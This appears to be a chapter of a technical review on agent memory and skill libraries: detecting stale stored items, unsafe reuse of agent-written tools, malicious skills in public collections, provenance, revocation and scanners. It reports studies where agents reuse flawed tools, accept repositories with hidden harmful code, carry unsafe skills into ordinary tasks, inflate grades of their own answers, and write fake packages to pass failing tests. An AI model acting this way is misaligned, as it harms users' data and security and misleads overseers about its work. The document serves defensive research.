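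When new information arrives, the paper's prototype, CUPMem, searches for older entries that the information might affect, including entries on related subjects. It then decides whether to keep each one, replace it, or mark it as stale or uncertain. With GPT-4o-mini, this raised the overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. The gain was greatest for requests that assumed the old fact, while ordinary requests reached only 32% and 43%.

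An experience library could use the same approach. When an agent working on the tide project learns that the port now reports times in UTC, it could search for everything that reads from that service and mark the saved image, both setup scripts and any related notes as doubtful. The next agent would then see a warning before it loaded any of them, even if nothing in the user's request suggested a problem.

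## Noticing from results that a stored item has gone stale

The checks by Fan and colleagues test for changes in the outside world before an agent uses a stored item. A library can also track whether the item works when used. If the tide project's repair record has nearly always worked and now fails one time in four, something has probably changed, even if the cause is unknown. But good items occasionally fail, so the library needs a rule for telling a real change from bad luck.

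*Many Steps into One* (Zhou, Rong and colleagues, 2026) analyses the rules that agents use to detect from results that a stored item has gone stale. It studies stored results, such as a program the agent has already written and tested, that let the agent answer in one step a question that would otherwise take several. A verifier, such as a unit test, checks a sample of the answers. Each check is called an audit, and the rule can use only the audited results.

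### How past successes hide new failures

The simplest rule adds one point to an item's score for each success, subtracts one for each failure and removes the item when its score reaches zero. *ExpeL* (2023) introduced an agent that extracts lessons from its own tasks and scores and removes them by nearly the same rule. A new lesson starts with two points, and a language model votes it up or down. Zhou and colleagues simplify this to one vote per audited use.

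Suppose the tide record has 40 points from 40 successes and no failures. A new package release then makes it fail a quarter of the time. Over the next 100 audited uses, it should succeed about 75 times and fail about 25 times. Its score would more than double to about 90 points (40 + 75 − 25), even though the record has become much worse.

| Failure rate after the change | Average change per use | How long the 40 points last |
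| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | +0.5 | Almost certainly forever |
| 50% | 0 | They run out eventually, but the average wait is infinite |
| 60% | −0.2 | About 200 uses |
| 100% | −1 | 40 uses |

If an item fails 25% of the time, the chance that its score ever falls one point below its current level is 0.25/0.75, or one in three. The chance that it ever falls 40 points is one third to the power of 40, which is less than one in a billion billion. Even an item that was bad from the start, and had only ExpeL's two starting points, would have an 89% chance of staying in the library forever.

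In one of Zhou and colleagues' experiments, an agent had stored a lookup that linked films to the Academy Awards for which their producers had been nominated. The lookup passed its first 90 audits. The researchers then gave a quarter of the relevant films a new producer, making Eminem, for instance, the producer of *Goodfellas*. The lookup failed 93 of its next 333 audits, yet its ExpeL-style score rose from 92 to 239.

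Other ways of counting have similar trouble. ACE, a system that builds up notes for an agent, counts helpful and harmful uses separately and flags a note when the harmful total reaches the helpful total. *SkillWiki* (2026) includes a lifetime success rate among its signs of a skill's health. After 40 successes followed by 100 uses at the new failure rate, the tide record's lifetime rate would still be 82%, and a maintainer could not tell from that number whether the record had always been mediocre or had recently broken.

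Counting works for items that fail more than half the time from the beginning, because they soon lose the few points they start with. *Selm* (2026) describes a library that removes a skill when its confidence score falls to zero or below. In one run on spreadsheet tasks, it removed three skills, and an agent using the final library reached 36.4% accuracy, versus 30.0% for an agent without skills. Counting works less well for an item that still succeeds more often than it fails, or one that has a long record of success before it breaks.

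One remedy is to ignore old results. The system in *Reflect After Failure* (2026) suspends a skill if, in the latest round of tasks, fewer than 90% of its runs finish properly or, given enough evidence, fewer than 60% of its valid answers are correct. But a skill whose accuracy fell from 95% to 75% would still pass the second test, and a skill that went unused in that round keeps its status.

### A score that cannot save up credit

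Statisticians have a standard method for spotting a change in a stream of results, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954. It keeps a score for suspicion, so failures raise it and successes lower it:

```
new score = max(0, old score + points)

points = +1 for a failure, −1 for a success
retire the item when the score reaches the threshold
```

The important part is the zero. After 40 successes the score is 0 and not −40, so the next failure counts in full.

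If the threshold is low, a short run of chance failures will retire an item that still works, and the agent will have to rebuild it unnecessarily. A higher threshold keeps stale items in use longer. The table applies Zhou and colleagues' formula to an item that fails 5% of the time when healthy and 25% when stale.

| Threshold | Average audited uses before a healthy item is retired by mistake | Average audited uses before a stale item is retired |
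| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 420 | 20 |
| 3 | 8,040 | 72 |
| 4 | 153,000 | 232 |
| 5 | 2.9 million | 716 |

Each extra point on the threshold makes false retirements about 19 times rarer but roughly triples the delay. The delay grows this quickly because the score still tends to fall after the item has gone stale. With three successes for every failure, the score drops by an average of 0.5 per use and reaches the threshold only when several failures happen to come close together. The floor at zero stops past successes from building up credit, but each failure still raises the score by too little.

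### Why one failure should count as about seven successes

The weight of each result should depend on how strongly it suggests that the item is stale or healthy. A stale item fails 25% of the time and a healthy one 5%, so a failure is five times as likely if the item is stale. A success is only weak evidence that the item is healthy, because a healthy item succeeds 95% of the time and a stale one still succeeds 75% of the time.

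Probabilities of independent results multiply, so their logarithms add. This makes the logarithm of each ratio the natural number of points:

```
failure:   ln(0.25 / 0.05) = 1.609 points towards "stale"
success:   ln(0.95 / 0.75) = 0.236 points towards "healthy"

0.236 / 1.609 = 0.147, or about 1/7
```

A success therefore cancels about one seventh of a failure, so in whole numbers the rule adds 7 for a failure and subtracts 1 for a success. On average, a healthy item now loses 0.6 points per use (0.05 × 7 − 0.95), and a stale one gains 1 point per use (0.25 × 7 − 0.75).

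The weighted score detects the change much sooner. When false retirements are about as rare as with a threshold of 4 in the table, it takes an average of 41 audited uses instead of 232. When they are about as rare as in the table's last row, it takes 54 instead of 716. In the film example, a weighted score with a threshold of 43 would have retired the lookup after 44 audits, when the lookup had given 103 outdated answers. Under the ExpeL-style rule, the lookup gave 894 before the experiment ended.

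The right weight for a failure depends on how often the item fails when healthy and when stale, so seven does not suit every item. Failures and successes should count equally if going stale raises the failure rate from 5% to 95%. If an item could never fail while healthy, a single failure would prove that something had changed. SetupX's published record on Poetry conflicts has 37 successes and 15 failures, a failure rate of 29% among the uses with a clear result. If going stale doubled that rate, each failure should count as only about 1.3 successes. When the stale failure rate is unknown, Zhou and colleagues recommend tuning the weights for the smallest change that matters.

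### How much evidence a new item needs

After the library retires an item, the evidence for the old version no longer counts, and the replacement needs evidence of its own. Zhou and colleagues test each new item in the background. The agent keeps solving problems from scratch while the verifier audits some of the answers the stored item would have given. The agent starts relying on the item only when the evidence for it is strong enough.

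If the facts change often, the trial may not finish in time. One number, the certification load, sums up how serious this problem is:

```
Θ = ν ln(1/δ) / (p KL)
```

- ν is how often the facts behind an item change, measured in changes per query.
- δ is the accepted risk of trusting a bad item at some point between two changes.
- p is the share of uses that the verifier audits.
- KL, short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, is how much an average audit helps to tell a good item from a bad one.

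Suppose a good item is right 95% of the time, a bad one 75%, and the accepted risk is 5%. The evidence needed and the evidence per audit are then:

```
needed:      ln(1/0.05) = 3.00
per audit:   KL = 0.95 × ln(0.95/0.75) + 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.25) = 0.144

3.00 / 0.144 = about 20.8 audits
```

If the verifier audits one use in ten, the item needs about 208 uses before the agent can rely on it.

### A busy item and a rare one

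In an example library with two items, one receives 99% of the queries and the other 1%, and the facts behind each change once every 10,000 queries on average. The certification load is 0.0001 × 3.00 / (0.1 × 0.144), or 0.0208.

| | Busy item | Rare item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all queries, π | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Queries that pass during its 208 trial uses | 210 | 20,800 |
| Share of its queries it can safely answer, e^(−Θ/π) | 97.9% | 12.5% |

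The rare item's trial lasts 20,800 queries' worth of time, but the item's facts usually change sooner. The item can therefore safely answer only 12.5% of its own queries, and the agent has to solve the rest from scratch.

Overall the library still covers 97.1% of queries, because nearly all of them go to the busy item. A library with 100 items like the rare one would cover only 12.5%. Auditing every use instead of one in ten would raise the rare item's share to 81%.

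Zhou and colleagues prove that no safe method can beat this limit in the worst case, when good items are only just good enough and the accepted risk is very small. Outside that case, items can need fewer audits. In their main experiment, the items that qualified under a similar test needed a median of 39 audits, while the formula gave more than 200 for typical items. Rare items, ranked 101st to 300th in popularity, still failed to qualify. They received an average of 7.5 to 14.5 audits, and none finished a trial.

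Many saved environments are probably rare items in this sense. If an agent loads one once a week and checks every result, collecting 21 results takes about five months. A library can collect them sooner by running the project's tests itself, as a clean replay does, instead of relying on ordinary use.

### The test on edited facts

Zhou and colleagues built their main test, KQA-Stream, from a public knowledge base. The test has 300 types of question that require two to four steps, such as finding a university's state and then the people who live there. An agent that solves a question can store the sequence as a lookup table for later questions of the same type. The researchers changed the underlying facts 24 times during each stream of 200,000 questions. The verifier audited 10% of uses.

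The test used five open models of up to 8 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. The results table shows the number of stale answers per 10,000 questions, meaning answers that were right when the agent stored its table but had since become wrong. None of the methods received notice of the changes.

| Model | ExpeL-style counter | ACE-style counter | Zhou and colleagues' method |
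| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 967 | 946 | 72 |
| Qwen3-4B | 795 | 783 | 85 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 657 | 650 | 82 |
| Mistral-7B | 298 | 294 | 42 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 480 | 445 | 51 |

The counters gave 7.0 to 13.5 times as many stale answers as the weighted score. Part of the gap is because the counters put every new table into service immediately and so used stored answers more often. To isolate the speed of detection, the researchers applied each rule to the same 156 stale tables with the same audits. The counters still had about half of those tables in service at the end, compared with 2% for the weighted score.

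Most of that difference came from saved-up credit, not from the weighting. The edits usually broke most of a table, so it failed more than half the time. For changes that large, the best weight for a failure is close to the weight of one success. On 217 smaller changes, the best weights were 5 to 7, as the theory predicts, but equal weights with a floor at zero took only 1.2 to 1.5 times as long.

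Fewer stale answers did not always mean better results overall. With Qwen3-8B, the new method reached 64.8% accuracy when it was told of every change, compared with about 61% to 62% for the counters and 38% for solving every question from scratch. But it used about 2.6 model calls per question, while the counters used fewer than two.

On a second test, which replayed real changes to Wikidata facts from 1992 to 2016, the counters were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than a version of the new method, although they gave three times as many stale answers. A typical yearly change affected only 3.3% of a table's answers, so trusting new tables immediately improved accuracy overall despite a few errors. In that situation, a user who can easily spot a wrong answer might prefer the counters, but someone who feeds the answers into another program might not.

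Notices of changes and audits of results work well together. When the researchers announced only half of the fact changes, discarding the affected tables left 325 stale answers per 10,000 questions. Adding the weighted score reduced this to 28. Fan and colleagues' checks could supply similarly partial notices, since they found 12 of 22 outdated skills.

### The test on stored programs

In a second experiment, which is closer to the use of stored tools, the agent had to write short Python functions for 521 programming tasks. It could save a working program and run it on later inputs for the same task. The researchers made programs go stale by revising the requirements (for example, asking for a sorted list) and by changing how parts of Python behaved.

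The counters gave 35 to 73 times as many stale answers as the new method, depending on the model. Averaged over the five models, the counters gave more than 500 stale answers per 10,000 queries, while the new method gave about 10. The new method used stored programs less often, but the ratio was still 36 among answers from stored programs.

The gap was larger than for facts because 86% of the programs that went stale had never failed before, so their first few failures were strong evidence that they had gone stale. The new method, which adjusts its weights to each program's own history, retired these programs after a median of 30 uses, or about three audits. The best rule with one set of weights for every program needed 874 uses.

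Accuracy was 84.9% with the new method, about 82% with the counters and 76.2% when the agent wrote every program from scratch. The new method took 23% fewer steps than starting from scratch but made 17% more model calls, because the agent keeps writing programs while a stored one is being tested.

The experiment provides little evidence about package updates, because revised requirements caused most of the staleness. Of the eight changes to Python, only the removal of some old type names broke many programs, and it affected fewer than 5% of programs in a pilot.

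### From answers to whole environments

Zhou and colleagues did not test saved environments, and their results depend on the verifier being correct and on each audit showing how reliable one item currently is. When they made the verifier wrong 5% of the time, new items needed nearly twice as many audits before they were trusted, and average accuracy fell from 43.6% to 37.0%. When the verifier was wrong 20% of the time, accuracy fell to 28.6%.

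The cause of a failure is also harder to identify for an environment. If the tide project's program crashes, the image may be stale, the user's file may be damaged, or the agent may have typed the wrong command. If agents used an image mainly for hard jobs, its record would include failures it did not cause.

Simsek (2026) measured this effect in *When to Forget* for a score called Memory Worth, the share of an item's uses that ended in success. In a simulation where some items came up mostly in difficult tasks, the score's correlation with the items' true usefulness was −0.33, so it ranked them partly backwards. Looking only at the hard tasks raised the correlation to a weak +0.14. Items that agents often retrieve together also share credit, regardless of which one helped.

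Simsek proposes Memory Worth for finding stale items, and in another simulation the scores of stale items fell to 0.17, while those of useful specialised items stayed at 0.77. But the proof that the score settles on the right value assumes that an item's success rate never changes, so it doesn't guarantee how quickly the score will fall when an item breaks.

### SetupX's delayed audit

SetupX, which ranks repair records partly by past success, uses a language model to decide whether a record helped. It postpones the decision because the effect of a fix may not be visible at once. The audit has four steps:

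1. When SetupX recommends records, it notes their names and the current position in the setup log.
2. The next time it searches for records, it takes up to five steps that followed that position.
3. A model reads those steps and gives each record a verdict. "Success" means that the agent followed the advice and the problem went away or improved. "Failure" means that the agent followed it and the problem remained or got worse. Unclear cases are "neutral".
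4. SetupX adds one to the record's count of successes or failures. A neutral verdict changes neither.

This is more informative than Memory Worth because the model checks whether the agent used the advice. If SetupX recommends three records and the agent follows only one, the other two should get no credit. The method also needs no special test for each problem.

However, the five-step limit can miss damage that appears later. In the DataHub example, the agent installed the wrong version of Node at step 7, and the error appeared at step 14. If a record had recommended that version, the audit could have ended after step 11 or 12 and counted the advice as a success. The published procedure also audits advice only when the agent searches again, so advice that solves the last problem of a setup may never be audited.

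The model's judgement can also be wrong. *EvoSpatial* (2026) evaluated a model that managed a library of skills and small tools for spatial reasoning. The model agreed with people on 85.3% of cases and accepted 8% of uses that the evidence did not support.

Mistaking failures for successes is especially harmful. Suppose a stale record fails 60% of the time, and the model mistakes a third of those failures for successes. It will then report failures in only 40% of uses, and a counter that weights successes and failures equally will keep adding credit. More audits would only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) makes this point about an analysis called Ratchet, and *Beyond Gain* (2026) notes that such a bias can silently stop items from being retired when retirement depends on success counts.

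A stronger model does not necessarily solve this. *Memory Reward Inflation in Self-Improving LLM Agents* (Asadolahi, Amini and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that grade their own stored answers and found that the agents gave wrong answers inflated scores. More capable models graded more accurately but still tended to misgrade the same answers. On a test of database queries, an agent's accuracy was 52.4% without memory, 54.0% with self-graded memory, and 56.9% with the inflated grades corrected.

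Asadolahi and colleagues recommend using evidence that has different weaknesses from the model, such as the results of running the code. SetupX already does this in part, because its judge reads the output of real commands. SetupX could also rerun the command that originally failed and record whether it now works.

SetupX adds the verdicts to lifetime totals, so old successes can again outweigh recent failures. *SetupX* leaves long-term testing to future work, so nobody has measured how long a stale record survives in its library. A suspicion score that cannot fall below zero would add only one number per record, and SetupX could update it with the same verdicts.

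## Reusing code that nobody has reviewed

Success counts like those in SetupX measure only whether a stored item does its job. An item that works every time can still expose private files or leave a machine open to attack.

Suppose an agent on the tide project writes a tool to unpack the archives of readings that the port sends. The port's archives are harmless, so the tool never checks where it will write the files inside them. It works, and the agent saves it. A year later, another user asks for help unpacking an archive from an unknown sender. The agent finds a tool with 40 successes and no failures, and uses it. The missing check could let a file from the archive overwrite something elsewhere on the machine. The 40 successes are no evidence that the tool is safe, because none of the port's archives could have exposed the flaw.

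An agent accepted the tool once, for one job, and each later agent relied on that decision without looking at the code again, so nobody decided that the tool was safe for strangers' files. OpenAgent forbids its apply agent from checking the files it loads. The user is unlikely to notice a problem either, because people usually see only an agent's final output, according to *SkillScope* (2026), which proposes limits on what stored skills may do.

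### Flaws, attacks and changes of setting

The archive tool is unsafe because of an honest mistake. The fake packages that agents write to get past failing tests are also unintentionally harmful. Other code is deliberately unsafe, like the skills in the ClawHavoc campaign. Code can also be safe for its original purpose but unsafe when an agent reuses it for something else.

No single safeguard covers all of these problems. A record of who wrote the code can help against attackers, but it wouldn't reveal the flaw in the archive tool, because the user's own agent wrote that tool. A code scan might find the missing check, but it wouldn't stop an agent from using a sound tool on the wrong data.

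There is little evidence that anyone reviews the skills in public collections. *After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) studied ClawHub, where people share skills for the OpenClaw agent. In June 2026, ClawHub listed 65,175 skills, and 78% had neither a star nor a comment. Of the skills whose text the researchers could read, 85% contained signs of privileged access, such as running commands or using passwords. That figure overstates the danger, since a web address in the text could count as a sign, but it suggests that most of these skills deserve a review.

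### Tools that agents make and reuse

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when agents build and reuse their own tools. They call it "misevolution" when an agent that learns from its own experience becomes harmful without anyone intending it.

They wrote 25 cases, each about a different type of security flaw. In each case, an agent received two similar tasks in a row. The first was harmless and gave the agent a reason to create and store a tool, while the second carried a security risk. One pair involved unpacking archives, much like the tide example. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the agent had handled the second task safely.

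Across eight models, the agents acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of cases. The stored tool was flawed in 34.5% of cases. In another 31%, the tool was sound but the agent used it unsafely, usually by leaving out a security check. Testing the tool before saving it could therefore have prevented only about half of the failures.

The paper's introduction gives a higher figure, "over 76%", but in the results 76% is the rate for the worst model, GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was also the judge, had the lowest rate, 56%. With 25 cases per model, a single case changes a model's rate by four percentage points, so the ranking of the models means little. The results also don't include a comparison with agents that wrote new code for the second task. Those agents might have made many of the same mistakes, so the 65.5% doesn't measure how much harm reuse adds.

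In a second experiment, Shao and colleagues tested whether agents would reject harmful outside code. They made 371 samples by hiding harmful code in copies of eight popular GitHub projects, then asked six models to turn each sample into a tool. The best model refused 7.3% of the samples, and the average was 2.9%. The instructions made a low refusal rate likely, because they told the agent to "mainly read the readme file instead of the code". But OpenAgent also chooses repositories by their READMEs, so the setup is fairly close to how real agents work.

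When the researchers told the agents to refuse unsafe projects, refusals rose to about 69% for the two models with reported results. Every project in the test was harmful, so it is unclear how many safe projects agents would refuse under the same instruction.

### Newer models

The models in those tests date from 2024 and 2025. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026), from the same laboratory, gives results for 11 newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro.

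| Study | Unsafe outcomes when reusing a tool | Harmful repositories accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shao and colleagues | 65.5% on average (56% to 76%) | 97% on average (93% to nearly 100%) |
| Liu and colleagues | 43% on average (24% to 56%) | 90% on average (82% to 95%) |

The newer models did better, but the two studies counted unsafe cases slightly differently. Liu and colleagues counted a case as unsafe only if the agent chose to reuse its stored tool, which may explain part of the drop. Under that definition, every model had to score zero before it had a library, because it had no stored tools to reuse. Their repository percentages do not correspond to whole numbers out of 371, so they probably left out some runs.

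They also tried a simple remedy, adding a reminder to the prompt that stored tools and downloaded code may be unsafe. The table shows results for five of the ten models they tested with the reminder, and the average for all ten.

| Model | Unsafe reuse, without and with the reminder | Harmful repositories accepted, without and with the reminder |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56%, 16% | 95%, 3% |
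| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 40%, 40% | 86%, 3% |
| GPT-5.2 | 24%, 20% | 84%, 21% |
| Grok-4 | 48%, 32% | 94%, 70% |
| Kimi K2 | 40%, 52% | 88%, 87% |
| Average of ten | 43%, 35% | 89%, 55% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that such reminders give only superficial protection. That understates the effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which went from accepting most harmful repositories to accepting about 3%. The conclusion does fit tool reuse, where the average fell by only two cases in 25. A possible reason is that an agent can spot hidden harmful code when it looks for it, but has nothing to spot when its own tool lacks a check. All 11 models are from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

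### Safe code in the wrong setting

Shao and colleagues also wrote five cases based on ordinary office work. In one, a user wants to remove personal details from a customer table that always has the same columns, including name and phone number. The agent writes a tool that deletes a fixed list of details. The next request is about medical records that will go to a company's commercial team and that also include age, gender, postal code and medication. The agent reuses its tool, which leaves the ages and postal codes in place, and someone could combine these to identify the patients.

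The tool worked exactly as it had before. The second request also encouraged reuse by mentioning a tight deadline and asking the agent to draw on existing capabilities. The case only illustrates the pattern and doesn't measure it, but the same pattern is easy to imagine elsewhere. In another of the five cases, the agent first shares an event poster through a public link and then has to share a draft financial report with the board.

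Jiang and colleagues define a skill as including an applicability condition, which tests whether the skill suits the current situation and goal. The condition for the customer tool could be that the table contains no personal details other than names and phone numbers. The medical table would have failed that test. Such a condition is difficult to write because the agent has to write it while working on customer data, before anyone has mentioned patients.

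Permission is limited in the same way. Under the rules in *Stored Is Not Supported* (2026), a paper on what an agent may conclude from its memory, access that a user grants for software development does not extend to a financial audit. An agent that reused a development environment for an audit would have to ask the user for access again.

### Harm that outlasts its source

*SkillJack* (Ying, Wu and colleagues, 2026) and *Practice Makes Unsafe* (Mao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) both found that harmful content can persist in the skills an agent derives from its experience, so deleting the original record of a bad task may not be enough.

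Mao and colleagues ran agents through sequences of 21 tasks. Half of the first 18 tasks were harmful, and the other half were similar but ordinary. The researchers then cleared everything except the skill library and gave the agent the last three tasks, which were all ordinary. They tested 21 combinations of an agent and a method for learning skills, all on the model MiniMax-M2.7. Every combination saved at least one unsafe skill. In 19 of them the agent retrieved an unsafe skill in a later task, and in 15 it then did harm during ordinary work.

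The library clearly caused the harm. Agents that did not learn skills did almost no harm in the final tasks, and replacing the harmful tasks in the history with ordinary ones cut the average rate of harm from 13.1% to 1.5%. Few libraries will be built from a history that is half harmful, so these rates do not predict how often harm would occur in normal use.

The experiment also shows why success is poor evidence of safety. Learning skills helped agents complete more ordinary tasks in 15 of the 21 combinations and more harmful tasks in 17. A saved procedure can contain both a useful routine and a dangerous step, and a library that ranks procedures by success will promote both.

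### Recording where each item came from

Provenance records are most useful when code comes from a harmful source. If a package turns out to be malicious, the owner of a library can use them to find every image, script and record that used it. In *MAP-Graph* (2026), a memory system for teams of agents, each new entry lists the sources and earlier entries the agent saw when writing it. The system can trace these links back from any entry, and it assigns less trust to every entry derived from a bad source.

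The links from an entry to its sources have to be complete, but a log of what an agent read only approximates what its output depends on (*MemShift*, 2026). The links should also be kept separate from the entry's text. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes agents that misattributed facts and credited them with authority they didn't have after plain-text memories no longer recorded their sources.

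Recording a source takes almost no effort, but acting on it can reduce reuse. In MAP-Graph, a derived entry is open only to agents that had access to all of its sources. If a repair record drew on private projects from two teams, perhaps neither team could use it. A library that excluded items of unknown origin would lose advice like EnvPilot's libgcc entry, which names no source.

Information from a genuine source can also be out of date. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of a booking confirmation that an agent can still trace to the hotel after someone cancels the booking. Similarly, an image built from official packages has perfect provenance even if those packages now have known flaws.

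### Withdrawing everything built from a bad source

Once the owner knows that a source is bad, the library has to stop using whatever came from it. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) found in *Revoked but Still Authoritative* that marking an item as withdrawn does not guarantee that it goes unused. They gave five memory systems an old company policy and its replacement, then had agents make a decision that the new policy governed. In one scenario, the old policy let a single reviewer approve new software.

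Two of the systems marked the old policy as withdrawn but still returned it, ranked above the new one. One did so by default and the other only after the researchers changed a setting. Agents using these systems took the forbidden action in 699 of 1,620 trials (43.1%). An instruction to ignore outdated facts lowered the rate only to 37.2%, because nothing in the retrieved text showed which policy was outdated. When the systems filtered out withdrawn items before the agents saw them, the agents never took the forbidden action.

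The filter adds almost no overhead, but it works only if the right items have been marked. When the researchers announced the change in ordinary text, three of the systems never marked the old policy. The experiment used written policies, and a library of images would need a similar filter when the agent chooses an image.

The larger cost is in how much has to go. Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026), in *Forget the Lineage*, studied memories that an agent had written from conversations. Their rule treats everything the model saw while writing a memory as a source of it. This is safer than guessing which sources mattered, but it also removes memories that merely came into contact with a withdrawn message. The chance that a memory survives is roughly:

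```
(1 − p)^f

p = share of all messages withdrawn
f = number of messages the memory was built from
```

If users withdraw 1% of messages, a memory built from four messages has a 4% chance of being lost, while one built from 130 has a 73% chance. The measured losses were close to this, at 3.8% of memories when the agent wrote from four messages at a time and 73% when it summarised whole sessions. Ameur and colleagues could restore much of what was lost by having the model rewrite the affected memories from the remaining messages.

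Writing each repair record from a short piece of a log helps keep the records separate. Images are harder to keep separate because one environment may contain hundreds of packages, and most scientific Python projects share a few of them. If the owner withdrew a version of NumPy that 100 images contained, rebuilding them all at HerAgent's rates would cost $18 to $45 and take 23 to 35 hours of machine time. That is affordable for a serious flaw. If a report was doubtful, the owner could suspend the images instead of deleting them and restore them if the report proved false.

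Filtering alone is not enough to protect secrets. Ameur and colleagues planted 71 secrets in conversations, asked the system to forget them and then searched all of its files. They recovered 70 after ordinary deletion, but none when the system encrypted each memory with a key that depended on the keys of its sources, so that destroying a memory's key also made everything derived from that memory unreadable. An access token in a saved image can spread to later images in the same way, although changing the token is simpler than finding every copy.

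### Asking for approval again

An approval covers only the version that someone reviewed. OpenAgent rewrites its notes after each run, and the same setup script can install different code a month later, so an agent may soon be using notes or code that nobody has reviewed. A library can detect such changes by storing a hash of the approved content and requiring a new review when the hash no longer matches.

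Solarin found that rebuilt images almost never match exactly, so an approval tied to an image's hash would lapse at nearly every rebuild, even if only a timestamp had changed. If the hash covered the setup script and a complete lockfile instead, a new review would be needed only when the instructions or packages changed. Reviewing notes after every run would take a person too long, but a model could check the edits and send the doubtful ones to a person.

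The closest evidence comes from SafeEvolve, a system by Mao and colleagues. A model checks each new or edited skill and removes unsafe steps before the system saves it. Agents did harm in 11 of 150 later tasks without this removal and in 6 of 150 with it, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

A hash would not have helped with the medical records, because the tool had not changed. A change of setting should also trigger a check, for example when the tool handles a new type of data or sends data to a new recipient. Shao and colleagues suggest having a model judge a tool's safety again each time an agent reuses it, but they did not test this.

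### Scanning before use

Scanning a saved image for vulnerabilities when an agent loads it can find flaws that researchers discovered after the image was saved. Other scanners check for malicious code. Both kinds of scan take much less work than rebuilding the environment, as long as their warnings are usually right.

Scanners often fail to separate harmful skills from harmless ones. *MaliciousSkillBench* (2026) tested a scanner from Cisco, which caught 6.5% of harmful skills and wrongly flagged 0.4% of harmless ones. Another scanner, SkillFortify, caught 55% but wrongly flagged 42%. In a library of 1,000 skills, 10 of them harmful, SkillFortify would catch five or six of the harmful skills and wrongly flag about 417 harmless ones. If agents rebuilt everything it flagged, they would lose about two-fifths of the work that reuse saves. The Cisco scanner would wrongly flag about four skills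 but would probably miss all or nearly all of the harmful ones.

Combining scanners is difficult because they often disagree. On ClawHub, three scanners disagreed about 23,702 of the 61,990 skills they had all examined. *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) reports that 82% of the skills with any warning were flagged by only one scanner, partly because the scanners look for different things. Blocking a skill only when all three flag it would let most problems through, while blocking on any warning would stop far too many skills.

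Xiong and Zhang compared the three scanners with human reviewers on a small set of skills. The scanners caught between 22% and 61% of the skills that the reviewers thought deserved a closer look. The reviewers' criteria covered more than malice, which makes the test harder for a scanner that looks only for attacks.

Mao and colleagues measured how several protections affected later work. One of them, SafeEvolve, also ranks skills by risk when an agent retrieves them and retires those linked to harm. Each row of the table covers 150 ordinary tasks in a new session.

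| Protection | Tasks with harm | Tasks completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 21.3% | 53.3% |
| SafeEvolve's controls, judging only usefulness | 8.0% | 72.0% |
| SecureClaw, a rule-based audit | 4.7% | 60.0% |
| SafeEvolve | 4.0% | 40.7% |
| SafeEvolve-UP, which tries to keep useful steps | 5.3% | 52.0% |

SafeEvolve had the lowest rate of harm, but it also reduced useful work the most. The gentler version lowered task completion by only 1.3 percentage points. SecureClaw caused less harm and completed more tasks than the gentler version, though the difference in harm was a single task. Managing the library for usefulness alone removed more than half of the harm and improved the work, so it is a sensible starting point.

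Most of the drop in task completion under SafeEvolve came from retiring skills. Without that step, agents completed 60.7% of tasks, and the harm rate rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%, a difference of two tasks in 150. Repairing a doubtful item in a library, or holding it for review, might therefore work better than removing it at the first sign of trouble.

### Isolation and narrow permissions

Isolation limits the damage from flaws and attacks that other checks miss. An agent needs the internet to install software but may not need it afterwards. The tide program, for instance, only needs to contact the port's web service. If its container can reach nothing else, harmful code in one of its packages cannot easily send the user's files to a stranger.

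*SkillScope* proposes setting permissions by task instead of by skill. It checks whether the user's request allows each sensitive action and whether the task needs it. If the user asks for a summary, a skill that can read and delete files would be allowed only to read them. This suits stored tools well, since the person who saved a tool cannot know what every later task will require.

Isolation keeps most of the savings from reuse, because the image stays the same and the agent has nothing to reinstall. But a program can fail if its permissions are too narrow. For example, if the port moved its service to a new address, the tide program would stop working until someone allowed that address. The studies by Shao and Liu and their colleagues compared prompts, not permissions, so they don't measure how much harm isolation would have prevented.

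Reviewing the code would probably have prevented some of the damage from flawed tools and hidden code, but it would not have protected the patients. The agent had permission to read the medical table and to prepare a file for the commercial team, and that file included the postal codes.
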